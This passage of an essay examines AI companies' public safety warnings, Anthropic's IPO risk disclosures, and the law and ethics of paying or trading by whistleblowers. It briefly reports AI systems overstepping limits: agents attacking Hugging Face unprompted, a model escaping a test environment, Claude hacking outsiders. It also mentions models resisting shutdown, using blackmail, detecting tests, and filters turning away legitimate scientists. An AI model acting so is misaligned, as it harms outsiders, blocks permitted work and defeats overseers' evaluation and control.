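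Investors' reactions are more informative. The Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in value in the two trading days after Amodei's September essay, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, because traders thought AI companies would buy fewer chips if they slowed down. Prices rebounded once Amodei and Altman had made clear that their companies would invest as much as before. The call for a slowdown evidently made AI shares in general less attractive to investors while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

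Investors reacted differently to the November essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, to $98.85. Investors may have liked the prospect of rules for everyone, or been relieved that Amodei asked for so little, but one morning's share price isn't enough to tell which.

#### Which laws the companies supported

The companies have not supported the same bills, which they presumably would if they were trying to capture regulation together. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California safety bill, while Anthropic asked for changes and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm helped fund a political group that opposes most state AI laws. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

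The split continued in 2026 over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI announced support for a California law on auditors around the time the governor signed it, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Support that late requires little sacrifice from a company and does almost nothing to help a bill pass.

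SB 53 is hard to explain as an attempt to burden start-ups, because its strictest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn, fits the capture explanation better, because it would have overridden parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, replied that Anthropic wanted Congress to override the states only in return for a very strong national standard. thezvi objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was nowhere near strong enough to justify that exchange. Cimino also said that Anthropic would revise the wording to leave states a larger role, which was a sensible concession, though Anthropic made it only after the leak.

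A company can also capture regulation by deciding how inspectors work. Hindustan Times reported that Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, complained that the companies were writing their own auditing standards instead of asking for more oversight from the centre. Even a rule that applies only to large firms may do little to restrain them if they choose the inspectors.

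### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for wanting slower progress: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

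He proposed three steps. First, each frontier AI company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to employees'. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law made agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the other two depended on its competitors and on governments.

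Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. This is a better version of the capture argument than the one about start-ups, because if every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei wrote that developers could gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The proposal may still be wise, but unlike an offer to slow down alone, it isn't a statement against interest.

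By the end of November, Anthropic had gone a little further alone. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. It also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model could help to improve the next one, about a fifth of the 60–90 days that Amodei wanted the law to require of everyone. A sincere company might well choose a shorter wait if it feared losing its lead to less careful ones, but an insincere company would also choose a delay that did it little harm.

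#### What Anthropic has given up

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, challenged Amodei with a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed to contradict its warnings. They included making deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and dropping a promise to slow or stop if the company couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Anthropic had also written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were mainly caused by a misconfiguration, a claim it later withdrew.

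thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints Amodei's answer. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the letter and the draft federal bill better, but offered a longer list of decisions that had cost it money. It had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 and withheld them from general release until June, when it had better protection against cyberattacks. It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. It also blocked requests about dangerous biology so aggressively that it turned away legitimate scientists, and competitors used this to win customers.

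The biology filters are the best evidence on the list because they annoy paying biologists and help rival salespeople, which is hard to explain as advertising. They could still protect Anthropic from lawsuits, since a customer who built a biological weapon with Claude would ruin the company. Withholding Mythos is weaker evidence because, although it probably cost Anthropic sales, calling a model "too dangerous to release" is also very good publicity. thezvi accepted that Amodei's decisions were costly, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to make them.

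There is also evidence on the other side. In February, Anthropic removed its promise to pause alone if its safeguards fell short, at a time when competition was intense. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility, and he may be right that a rigid promise can produce silly results. But intense competition makes pausing expensive, which is when a promise to pause is most useful.

### Altman and the delayed listing

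On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety", he thought it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". In the same interview, also covered in Mint's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026), he called a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade "unacceptable".

Altman's decision to put off going public, which could value OpenAI at $1 trillion, would be strong evidence of sincerity if safety were his only reason. But OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, after SpaceX's shares jumped and then fell sharply (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Markets were still unsettled in September, so Altman may have been influenced by both safety and market conditions and mentioned only safety, the more admirable reason.

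OpenAI's treatment of its models is more persuasive. It stopped training its most capable systems after one of them escaped a secure test environment, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its instructions. Each decision gave competitors time to catch up. Still, OpenAI released another model on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

### What US law makes a company tell investors

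Anthropic's warning to investors differs from Amodei's essays because the law required much of it. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Its main part, the prospectus, describes the business and the shares to buyers.

The company must disclose certain *material* facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder would very probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court said that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its size. A reasonable investor would want to know about a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the value of a $1.5 trillion company, because the expected loss is $7.5 billion.

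This test is hard to apply to extinction. thezvi remarked that if Anthropic's AI kills everyone, its shares and bonds will perform identically. No investor could avoid the loss by buying something else. The law deals with harm to the investment, so lawyers have more reason to describe the lawsuits, bans and lost customers that would follow a smaller disaster.

These dangers go in a section called "risk factors". The SEC's rules require companies to explain in plain English, under clear headings, what makes the investment risky. The rules discourage warnings that could apply to any company. If the section exceeds 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

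Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives companies a strong reason to put too much in their registration statements. Buyers can sue if the statement contained a false material statement or omitted a fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing they investigated carefully, but the company can't use that defense. Damages can't exceed the offering price, so in theory Anthropic's sale exposed it to claims of up to $81.3 billion, while adding another page of warnings costs almost nothing by comparison.

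Even a long list of risks can mislead investors if it describes a danger as merely possible when it has already happened. The federal appeals court for California has let investors sue Google's parent company and Facebook on those grounds. An AI company whose agents have already escaped from a test therefore can't safely write only that agents *might* escape. Congress protects some forecasts from lawsuits if companies add specific cautions, but not forecasts made in IPOs. Courts apply a similar doctrine of their own to prospectuses, so detailed warnings still help protect a company going public.

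#### Limits on publicity

The law also restricts what a company may say before it sells shares. Until it publicly files the registration statement, it may not offer the shares to the general public, and the SEC can treat publicity that stirs up interest in them as an offer. Submitting a confidential draft doesn't lift this restriction. The company may still publish ordinary business information, ask large institutional investors whether they might buy, and announce a few basic facts about the sale under Rule 135. Anthropic used that rule on 1 June to announce that it had submitted a draft, that it had not set the price or number of shares, and that the notice was not an offer.

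After the public filing, a company can circulate the draft prospectus and meet investors, but it can't complete sales until the registration takes effect. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company must wait at least 15 days after filing before starting its road show, a series of presentations to investors. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and set a price range 15 days later, on 10 November.

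Amodei's September essay therefore appeared in the most restricted period. Badly timed publicity can cause trouble. After Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 IPO, Google added the whole interview to its prospectus. An essay about policy is easier to defend than an interview about a company's prospects, but Amodei also predicted in his essay that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. If Anthropic's lawyers had seen the essay as an advertisement for the shares, they would have had good reason to discourage it.

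### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's public S-1 devotes 93 of its 335 pages (about 28%) to risk factors. SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed its shares in June, used 38 of 277 pages (about 14%). The comparison is rough because SpaceX also launches rockets, while Anthropic sells only AI. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks. The length of Anthropic's list may reflect legal caution more than its founders' fears.

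Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also wrote that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to preserve themselves. It added that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

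In an earlier draft, which journalists saw in September, Anthropic conceded that models may detect when it is testing them, and that this significantly limits its ability to judge whether they are safe. The evaluator whose model behaved better in tests has the same problem. The admission is bad advertising because it gives anyone thinking of relying on Anthropic's safety results a reason to be cautious.

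thezvi still thought that the S-1 played the danger down "quite a lot". It mentions existential risk briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem, in his reading, because Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Many of the warnings do end with harm to "our business", which is an odd place to end a sentence about machines acting beyond human control. The form partly explains this, since risk factors are about the investment. But Evan Hubinger had put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and investors might reasonably have wanted to know whether the company's founders agreed.

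If thezvi is right, his criticism counts against the advertising explanation. Investors were the people Anthropic most needed to impress, and it spoke to them about extinction more quietly than Amodei and Hubinger had spoken to the public. The company apparently didn't expect fear of extinction to sell shares. It did promote the technology's power, describing a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. thezvi concluded that such self-improvement was Anthropic's core business plan. In September, Amodei had written that self-improvement must be "pursued very carefully, if at all".

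The wish for protection from lawsuits explains the 93 pages well, but it explains the essays poorly. A lawyer worried about being sued by future victims would hardly want the chief executive to publish how his industry's products might take over the internet. The September essay also led to demands for more liability. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Congressman Ro Khanna responded to the essay by calling for civil and criminal penalties.

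Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, well above the offer price of $83, but briefly fell below the offer price the following week. We can infer little about the warnings from these prices, because buyers knew about the company's rapid growth as well as its risks. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the models were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders would struggle to sue over such a vague promise, and it is harder to check than the six-week training delay.

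### May a company that believes its warning keep building?

David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that AI capabilities could outpace safety. Many people find this absurd because they expect anyone who thinks a product might kill everyone to stop making it.

In his November essay, Amodei answers that developers can reduce the danger by training, testing and restricting their models carefully, so he rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice". He argues that other companies will build powerful AI even if Anthropic stops, and that by staying at the frontier, Anthropic can show that safety measures are practical and press competitors to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He also thinks that a pause would deny people enormous medical benefits and could let authoritarian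 states build powerful AI first.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Without the careful company, its rivals build powerful AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If it joins them, it has a 40% chance of getting there first, and the risk is then 10%. But the extra competition makes the others hurry, so the risk is 24% if one of them wins. The overall risk is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 24% = 18.4%

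so joining helps slightly. If competition instead raised the others' risk to 28%, the overall figure would be 20.8%, and the careful company would have made the world more dangerous. The break-even point is just under 27%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

The best objection is that the people bearing the risk never agreed to it. Even in the favourable case, the company takes part in a project with an 18.4% chance of catastrophe, and keeps much of the profit if all goes well. A surgeon can't operate on an unwilling patient just because a worse surgeon was about to do it. Every company can also tell itself that it is the careful one, and if five do so, they may create the race that each uses to justify taking part. Their founders and staff also have good reason to distrust the argument, because they become very rich by accepting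 it.

Amodei could reply that refusing to take part doesn't give the public a choice either, if the other companies carry on. This is a fair answer to anyone who asks Anthropic to stop alone, but it doesn't justify building as fast as the leading company can, and it gives Anthropic a duty to support laws that would restrain it along with everyone else. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a ban or a pause infeasible and undesirable. He would have a stronger case for continuing if he named the conditions under which he would accept a ban or a pause.

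He does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But the company has dropped its earlier promise to pause, so outsiders have little reason to rely on his statement unless Anthropic specifies what evidence would convince it and lets the embedded evaluators announce when they have found it. Public shareholders couldn't prevent Anthropic from stopping, because its seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

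## May a whistleblower be paid, or trade on what they know?

Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, an employee who learns of a danger there before the public does could profit by selling shares in time. The sale would pass the loss to a buyer who doesn't know about the danger, and American law often treats it as fraud. American agencies also pay some informants millions of dollars for reporting wrongdoing, but that money comes out of the wrongdoer's penalty.

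### How American awards work

The SEC pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The award is 10–30% of all the money the agency collects, not just the part above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists important evidence, continued help and use of the company's internal channels as factors that raise the percentage, although internal reporting isn't required. Waiting unreasonably long or taking part in the misconduct lowers it. In fiscal year 2025, the agency cut eight awards for delay and four because the informant had joined in the misconduct or profited from it.

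Most informants receive no award. The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, some 12,000 of them from two people, and awarded a little over $60 million to 48 individuals. It also issued final denials to 275 people, so about 15% of those who got a final decision received an award. One informant saved investigators a great deal of time but received nothing because the SEC hadn't collected any money from the wrongdoers.

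Total awards had been over $255 million a year earlier, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*. Even so, in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise expected more reports about AI because regulators still prioritised AI-related conduct and the public was growing more sceptical of the technology.

The False Claims Act, by contrast, lets a private person, called a relator, sue someone who has defrauded the federal government. The complaint stays secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case. A successful relator gets 15–25% of the money recovered if the department takes over, and 25–30% if it doesn't. The defendant can owe three times the government's loss. Suppose an AI company sells the army a $20 million system after falsely certifying that it passed a safety test. If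 the court counts the whole price as a loss, the company owes up to $60 million, and the employee who exposed the fraud could receive $9–15 million if the department took over the case.

### Birkenfeld took the money and Ben-Artzi refused it

Bradley Birkenfeld, an American banker at UBS in Geneva, helped rich Americans hide money from the tax authorities. In 2007 he told US authorities how the bank's business worked. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 and handed over clients' names. Prosecutors said Birkenfeld had concealed his dealings with his largest client, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy and went to prison. In September 2012, weeks after his release, the Internal Revenue Service awarded him $104 million under its own reward programme.

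A rule that denied awards to everyone involved in a fraud would exclude many of the best witnesses. Outsiders could hardly have learned what Birkenfeld knew, because he learned it by doing the work. Still, many people find it offensive that someone who took part in a fraud should get rich by reporting it. Reducing the award for culpability, as the SEC does, is a reasonable compromise.

Eric Ben-Artzi, a risk officer at Deutsche Bank, reported that the bank had overstated the value of a large portfolio of derivatives during the financial crisis. He lost his job in 2011. The SEC fined the bank $55 million in 2015 and later offered Ben-Artzi half of a $16.5 million award. In August 2016 he announced in the Financial Times that he was turning down his share. He argued that the shareholders paying the fine were among the victims, while the executives responsible kept their bonuses.

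Ben-Artzi's complaint is about who paid the penalty. If the SEC had taken the money from the executives, he would have had little reason to refuse his award. The same problem would arise at a frontier AI company, where a fine would partly fall on junior employees who own shares and knew nothing about the violation.

### Do awards bring in better information?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009) examined 216 reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, came second with 14.5%, and the SEC found only 6.6%, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010).

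Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Healthcare employees can sue for a reward under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills. The difference suggests that money matters, though healthcare workers may also be more willing to report fraud because patients could get hurt. In an earlier version of the work, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that the rewards helped to detect fraud without increasing frivolous lawsuits.

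Awards may also prevent fraud, an effect that counting tips doesn't measure. Chicago Booth describes research by Lee on states that passed their own false claims laws. A company became exposed to such a law if the state's pension fund owned its shares. Accounting fraud appeared to become less likely at these companies, and their audit fees tended to fall by 5%, perhaps because the auditors saw less risk.

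People who receive awards rarely say that they blew the whistle for the money. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello interviewed 26 people who had helped to bring successful federal cases against drug makers. The whistleblowers most often gave integrity, justice and altruism as their reasons, and only six had set out to use the False Claims Act. Of the 22 who worked for the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. Their awards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of about $3 million, but they generally felt that the money had not made up for what they went through. Half reported health problems caused by stress.

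Bankhead (2010) notes the researchers' warnings that people may misremember their motives or give the answers that sound best, and that whistleblowers whose cases failed may have had worse experiences. Someone with $3 million may also find it easier to say that money wasn't the point.

Whistleblowers may describe their own motives flatteringly, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each of their 30 cases. They still found moral motives far more often than financial ones (at least 87% against 27%). At least a third of the whistleblowers also seemed to hold a grudge. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (a range because some records are unclear), and 43–57% damaged their careers.

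We can't infer from the 27% how many people would respond to an award, because only four of the 30 reported through a procedure that could have paid them. The sample of famous cases is also small and mostly American. It is better evidence that money and conscience often go together than of how common either is.

#### When money weakens the sense of duty

An award could also discourage reporting if it makes a moral act feel like a sale. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel gave more than 2,000 American employees a story about a company breaking the law and varied the legal incentives for reporting it, such as a reward, a legal duty to report, or protection from retaliation. Money made the most difference when people didn't find the misconduct very offensive. When they were outraged, a reward added little and could even make them less willing to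 report. A small reward could be worse than none, presumably because people then saw reporting as badly paid work rather than a duty.

The participants made these predictions about an imaginary employer and had nothing to lose. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that rewards increase reporting in experiments but that the evidence on whether they displace moral motives is mixed. If Feldman and Lobel are right, an AI employee who notices misleading paperwork may need a reward to report it, but one who has seen a model help make a weapon needs protection more than a reward.

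Paying for tips also attracts bad ones. Beri and Baker reply that companies will still have reason to obey the law as long as false tips rarely succeed, however many people send them. This is a good answer for an agency that investigates privately before it acts, but it wouldn't justify paying people to warn the public, because a false alarm on X does damage before anyone checks it.

### Britain's case against rewards

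In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking asked financial regulators to look into American-style awards. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority recommended against them in a July 2014 note, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*. They argued that awards help only the few informants whose evidence leads to a large fine, and do nothing to protect the rest. They also warned that a programme would be expensive to run, that employees might make malicious reports, lure colleagues into misconduct or bypass internal channels, and that a defence lawyer could tell a court that the main witness stood to earn millions.

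The regulators also saw no empirical evidence that awards increased the number or quality of reports. That was too strong, since Dyck and colleagues had already published their healthcare comparison, although it concerned lawsuits rather than tips to a financial regulator. The regulators' point about witnesses is more persuasive, but it matters less when the informant leads investigators to documents, because the documents prove the case regardless of who pointed them out.

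Britain has since moved towards paying whistleblowers. In 2023 the competition authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In November 2025 the tax authority began offering 15–30% of the extra tax it collects in cases worth at least £1.5 million. A bill to create an independent Office of the Whistleblower, which would set standards and order remedies for people who suffer retaliation, has made slow progress since late 2024, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. A British AI employee with evidence of a dangerous model couldn't claim either reward, because they cover only cartels and tax.

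### When the danger breaks no law

An American researcher whose model helped her make a biological weapon is hardly better off. She could report it to every federal agency and earn nothing, because an award is at most 30% of the penalty and there would be no penalty. She could qualify only if her company had also lied about the model to investors or to a government customer. Awards based on penalties therefore encourage employees to look for a false statement instead of describing the danger. They also pay more for exposing a $500 million accounting fraud than for revealing a flaw that breaks no law but could kill a thousand people.

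Legislators could make it an offence for an AI company to break its own published safety policy, which would create a penalty to share with the whistleblower. Beri and Baker favour paying AI whistleblowers a share of penalties, possibly above the SEC's 30% because employees may be giving up lucrative careers. They add that the share must stay below 100%. If a $10 million fine produced a $12 million award, the company and the informant could arrange a violation and split the extra $2 million. But even a generous share would be useless if the company's policy permitted the danger or the company hadn't written a policy.

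A public body could instead pay fixed sums for important evidence of danger, as software companies pay "bug bounties" to people who find security flaws. But if the body pays more for frightening results, employees will produce them, and readers will have reason to discount them, as they would any warning from someone who profits by giving it. It would do better to pay for careful, reproducible tests, whatever they find.

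Compensation would avoid much of this problem. The researcher's full grant of 4,800 shares is worth $960,000 at $200 a share. A fund financed by a levy on AI companies could replace the shares and salary she loses by giving a well-founded warning, and pay her lawyers. She would end up no richer than if she had kept quiet, so she would have little financial reason to exaggerate. The fund would have to decide whether she lost her job because of the warning and what her shares would have been worth, and companies would dispute both. But it would cover the losses that keep people silent, which awards for reporting lawbreaking do only by chance.

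### Dirks and the Equity Funding fraud

Most American insider trading law comes from a general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. The best-known insider trading ruling about a whistleblower is *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), which arose after a life insurance company faked much of its assets.

On 6 March 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of Equity Funding, told the stock analyst Raymond Dirks that fraud had vastly inflated the company's reported assets. Secrist said regulators had ignored similar complaints from employees, and urged Dirks to check the story and make it public. Dirks flew to Los Angeles, where senior managers denied the fraud, but some employees confirmed it. He asked a Wall Street Journal reporter to write about it. The reporter doubted that a fraud so large could have stayed hidden, and feared a libel suit.

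Dirks also talked openly to clients and other investors, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding securities. Within two weeks the share price fell from $26 to less than $15, and on 27 March the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in the shares. California officials then seized the company's records and found evidence of the fraud. All 22 people later indicted pleaded guilty or were convicted of at least one charge.

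The SEC censured Dirks for passing the information to people who were likely to trade on it. In its view, anyone who knowingly received confidential information from an insider had to publish it or refrain from trading. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, and reasoned as follows:

1. Merely having secret information doesn't oblige anyone to disclose it before trading. The duty comes from a relationship of trust, such as the one between a company's insiders and its shareholders.
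2. Dirks had no such relationship with Equity Funding's shareholders. He could take on an insider's duty only if the insider had broken that duty by telling him, and he knew or should have known it.
3. Whether the insider broke the duty depends on whether he personally benefited from the disclosure. A benefit could be money, a reputation that will bring in future earnings, or the satisfaction of giving a valuable tip to a relative or friend who trades.
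4. Secrist and the other employees gained nothing and wanted to expose the fraud. They had broken no duty to shareholders, so Dirks hadn't either.

The test of personal benefit therefore makes motive matter in law, though it hardly matters to whether a warning is right. In *Dirks v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, the U.S. Supreme Court wanted judges to look for objective signs of a benefit rather than try to work out what the insider was thinking. Justice Harry Blackmun objected in his dissent that this excused a knowing breach of duty just because the insider didn't do it for gain. Secrist's motive made no difference to the losses of the people who bought $16 million of nearly worthless securities.

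Blackmun was right about the buyers, but the majority had a good reply: without Dirks, Equity Funding would have cheated new investors for longer. His clients' sales also helped expose the fraud, because the falling price led the exchange to act. Dirks could still have gone to the SEC sooner. He took it his evidence only on 27 March, three weeks after Secrist's call, although a California official had already passed on Secrist's charges. The Court noted that trading on inside information may "fall below ethical standards of conduct" even when it is legal.

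### Watkins, Markopolos and the short sellers

Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman in an August 2001 memo that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She sold about $31,000 of Enron shares that month and roughly $17,000 more in the autumn. Enron went bankrupt in December, and a congressional committee published her memo the following month. Nobody charged her, but when she testified against Enron's former leaders in 2006, she accepted that she had known more than the market and that the sales had not been proper.

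Her warning was accurate, and she gave it to the person best placed to act, but that did not help the strangers who bought her shares. The sales were unfair, though they are easier to forgive because the sums were small and she may have been as frightened as any employee with savings in a failing company.

Harry Markopolos never worked for Bernard Madoff. His employer, a Boston investment firm, wanted a product to compete with Madoff's fund, and Markopolos concluded that Madoff's returns were impossible. He repeatedly warned the SEC from 2000 onwards, but the fraud collapsed only in December 2008. Beri and Baker count Markopolos as the only person in their sample who may have acted purely for money. That seems doubtful, because he thought it highly likely that Madoff was running a giant Ponzi scheme, and he explained in his 2005 submission that no reward was available for exposing one. He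 could claim a reward if Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders, but he thought that unlikely.

Short sellers who publish accusations openly seek to profit from them. In September 2020 Hindenburg Research, which had bet against the truck maker Nikola, revealed that a truck in one of the company's videos had been rolling downhill rather than driving under its own power. Nikola settled with the SEC for $125 million, and a jury convicted its founder of fraud, though President Trump later pardoned him. An outsider using public or honestly obtained information can usually bet before publishing, because she owes the company's shareholders no duty of trust.

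A short seller's bet pays for investigations that nobody else would fund, which may be why short sellers did so well in the figures from Dyck and colleagues. But he can also profit from a false accusation if the price falls before anyone refutes it. He should therefore disclose the bet prominently and link to the evidence. If he tells readers the shares are worthless while planning to close his bet after a 10% drop, he misleads them even if every fact he gives is true.

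### Selling shares before a warning

An AI company's employee is an insider like Watkins, not an outside short seller like Hindenburg. Suppose the researcher's company has listed its shares and she now owns 1,200 of them, worth $200 each. She expects her test result to cut the price by 10%, so she would avoid a loss of $24,000 by selling before she publishes it. If the result would matter to a reasonable investor, selling first is probably insider trading. The ban on fraud that underlies insider trading law also covers private companies, so it applies if she sells in a tender offer to investors who don't know about the test.

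By selling her shares before she gives the warning, the researcher harms another shareholder, even if the buyer would have paid the same price to someone else. That other shareholder would have sold to the buyer and escaped the loss, but is instead left with shares that are about to fall. Worse, the researcher has a reason to delay the warning until she has finished selling, while people remain in danger.

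She could publish first and sell once the market has absorbed the news. That would cost her $24,000 but avoid insider trading, though she might still have broken her confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's staff have less choice about timing. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use a 10b5-1 plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The SEC requires at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) reported that the co-founders cannot sell most of their shares for a year.

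These plans help an honest whistleblower, since she can show that she arranged the sale before she knew about the danger. But if her plan will sell shares on 1 March and she finds the fault on 20 February, she may be tempted to wait until 2 March to publish. If she waits, a court might decide that she hadn't operated the plan in good faith. Even if it didn't, delaying the warning by ten days would be wrong.

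| What she does | Likely position in US law | Main moral objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reports fraud to the SEC and takes an award | Lawful | None, unless she waits for the penalty to grow |
| Sells under a plan made before she knew of the danger | Usually lawful | None, unless she times the warning to suit the sale |
| Sells after finding the danger, then warns | Probably insider trading if the danger is material | Another investor bears her loss |
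| Gives evidence of fraud to an investor and takes nothing | *Dirks* may protect both from insider-trading charges | The investor profits from people who don't know |
| Does the same for a share of the profit | Insider trading | She sells what she owes to the public |
| Bets against a rival or supplier using her employer's secrets | May be fraud against her employer | She exploits information she holds in trust |

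The last row matters in AI because news about one company moves the shares of many others. Dario Amodei's September essay sent technology shares down, so anyone who had read a draft could have profited by betting against chip makers, without trading Anthropic shares. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) that a person can commit fraud by trading on confidential information taken from someone who trusted them, even if the shares are in another company.

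Jacob Coxon's warning raises fewer legal problems, because he relied mostly on public facts and his own opinions. A former employee who bet against AI shares before publishing such a thread would look more like a short seller, as long as he used nothing confidential, but readers would still deserve to know about the bet.

### Betting on a prediction market

Prediction markets let people bet on events, and some take bets on what AI companies will do next, which the companies' employees may already know. In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on these markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The company did not name the person or describe the bets. The analytics firm Unusual Whales had found 77 suspicious positions on events connected with OpenAI, including more than $309,000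 that 13 new accounts bet in the hours before OpenAI announced a web browser. Rumours or luck could also explain the timing, so it doesn't prove that insiders placed the bets.

Prosecutors have begun to charge engineers with trading on their companies' confidential information, though neither case described here involved someone who meant to give a warning. On 27 May 2026 they accused Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, of using the company's unpublished search rankings to bet about $2.7 million on Polymarket and make about $1.2 million, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* (2026). They charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In September he asked the court to dismiss the case. His defence is that he was just gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He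 Was Just Gambling* (2026). That month prosecutors also charged two Robinhood engineers who had allegedly used the company's plans to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, according to Protos' *Robinhood engineers charged over fraudulent Hyperliquid trades*.

The law on such bets is still unsettled. Commodities fraud requires the bet to count as a "swap", meaning the event must have a possible financial, economic or commercial consequence. In the case of a soldier accused of betting on secret plans for Venezuela, a federal judge let the charges go ahead but put off deciding whether the bets were swaps, according to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). The launch of a commercial AI model fits the definition more easily than a military raid does, so an AI employee would have a weaker case for arguing that the bet was only gambling.

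Suppose contracts that pay $1 if the researcher's model misses its launch date cost 10 cents each. She buys 50,000 of them for $5,000 and then publishes her test result. If the company delays the launch, she collects $50,000. Her bet earns $45,000, while the fall in her shares costs her $24,000. Readers who know only about the shares would think she was speaking against her interest, when she was $21,000 better off. She would also have a reason to describe the result as alarmingly as possible just before the deadline.

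Such bets might also warn the public. If insiders bet heavily on a delay, the price rises and everyone can see that something may be wrong, without anyone risking her job by speaking. But people couldn't tell from the price whether the model was dangerous or the marketing team was behind schedule.

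## Which laws and company policies protect AI insiders who warn?

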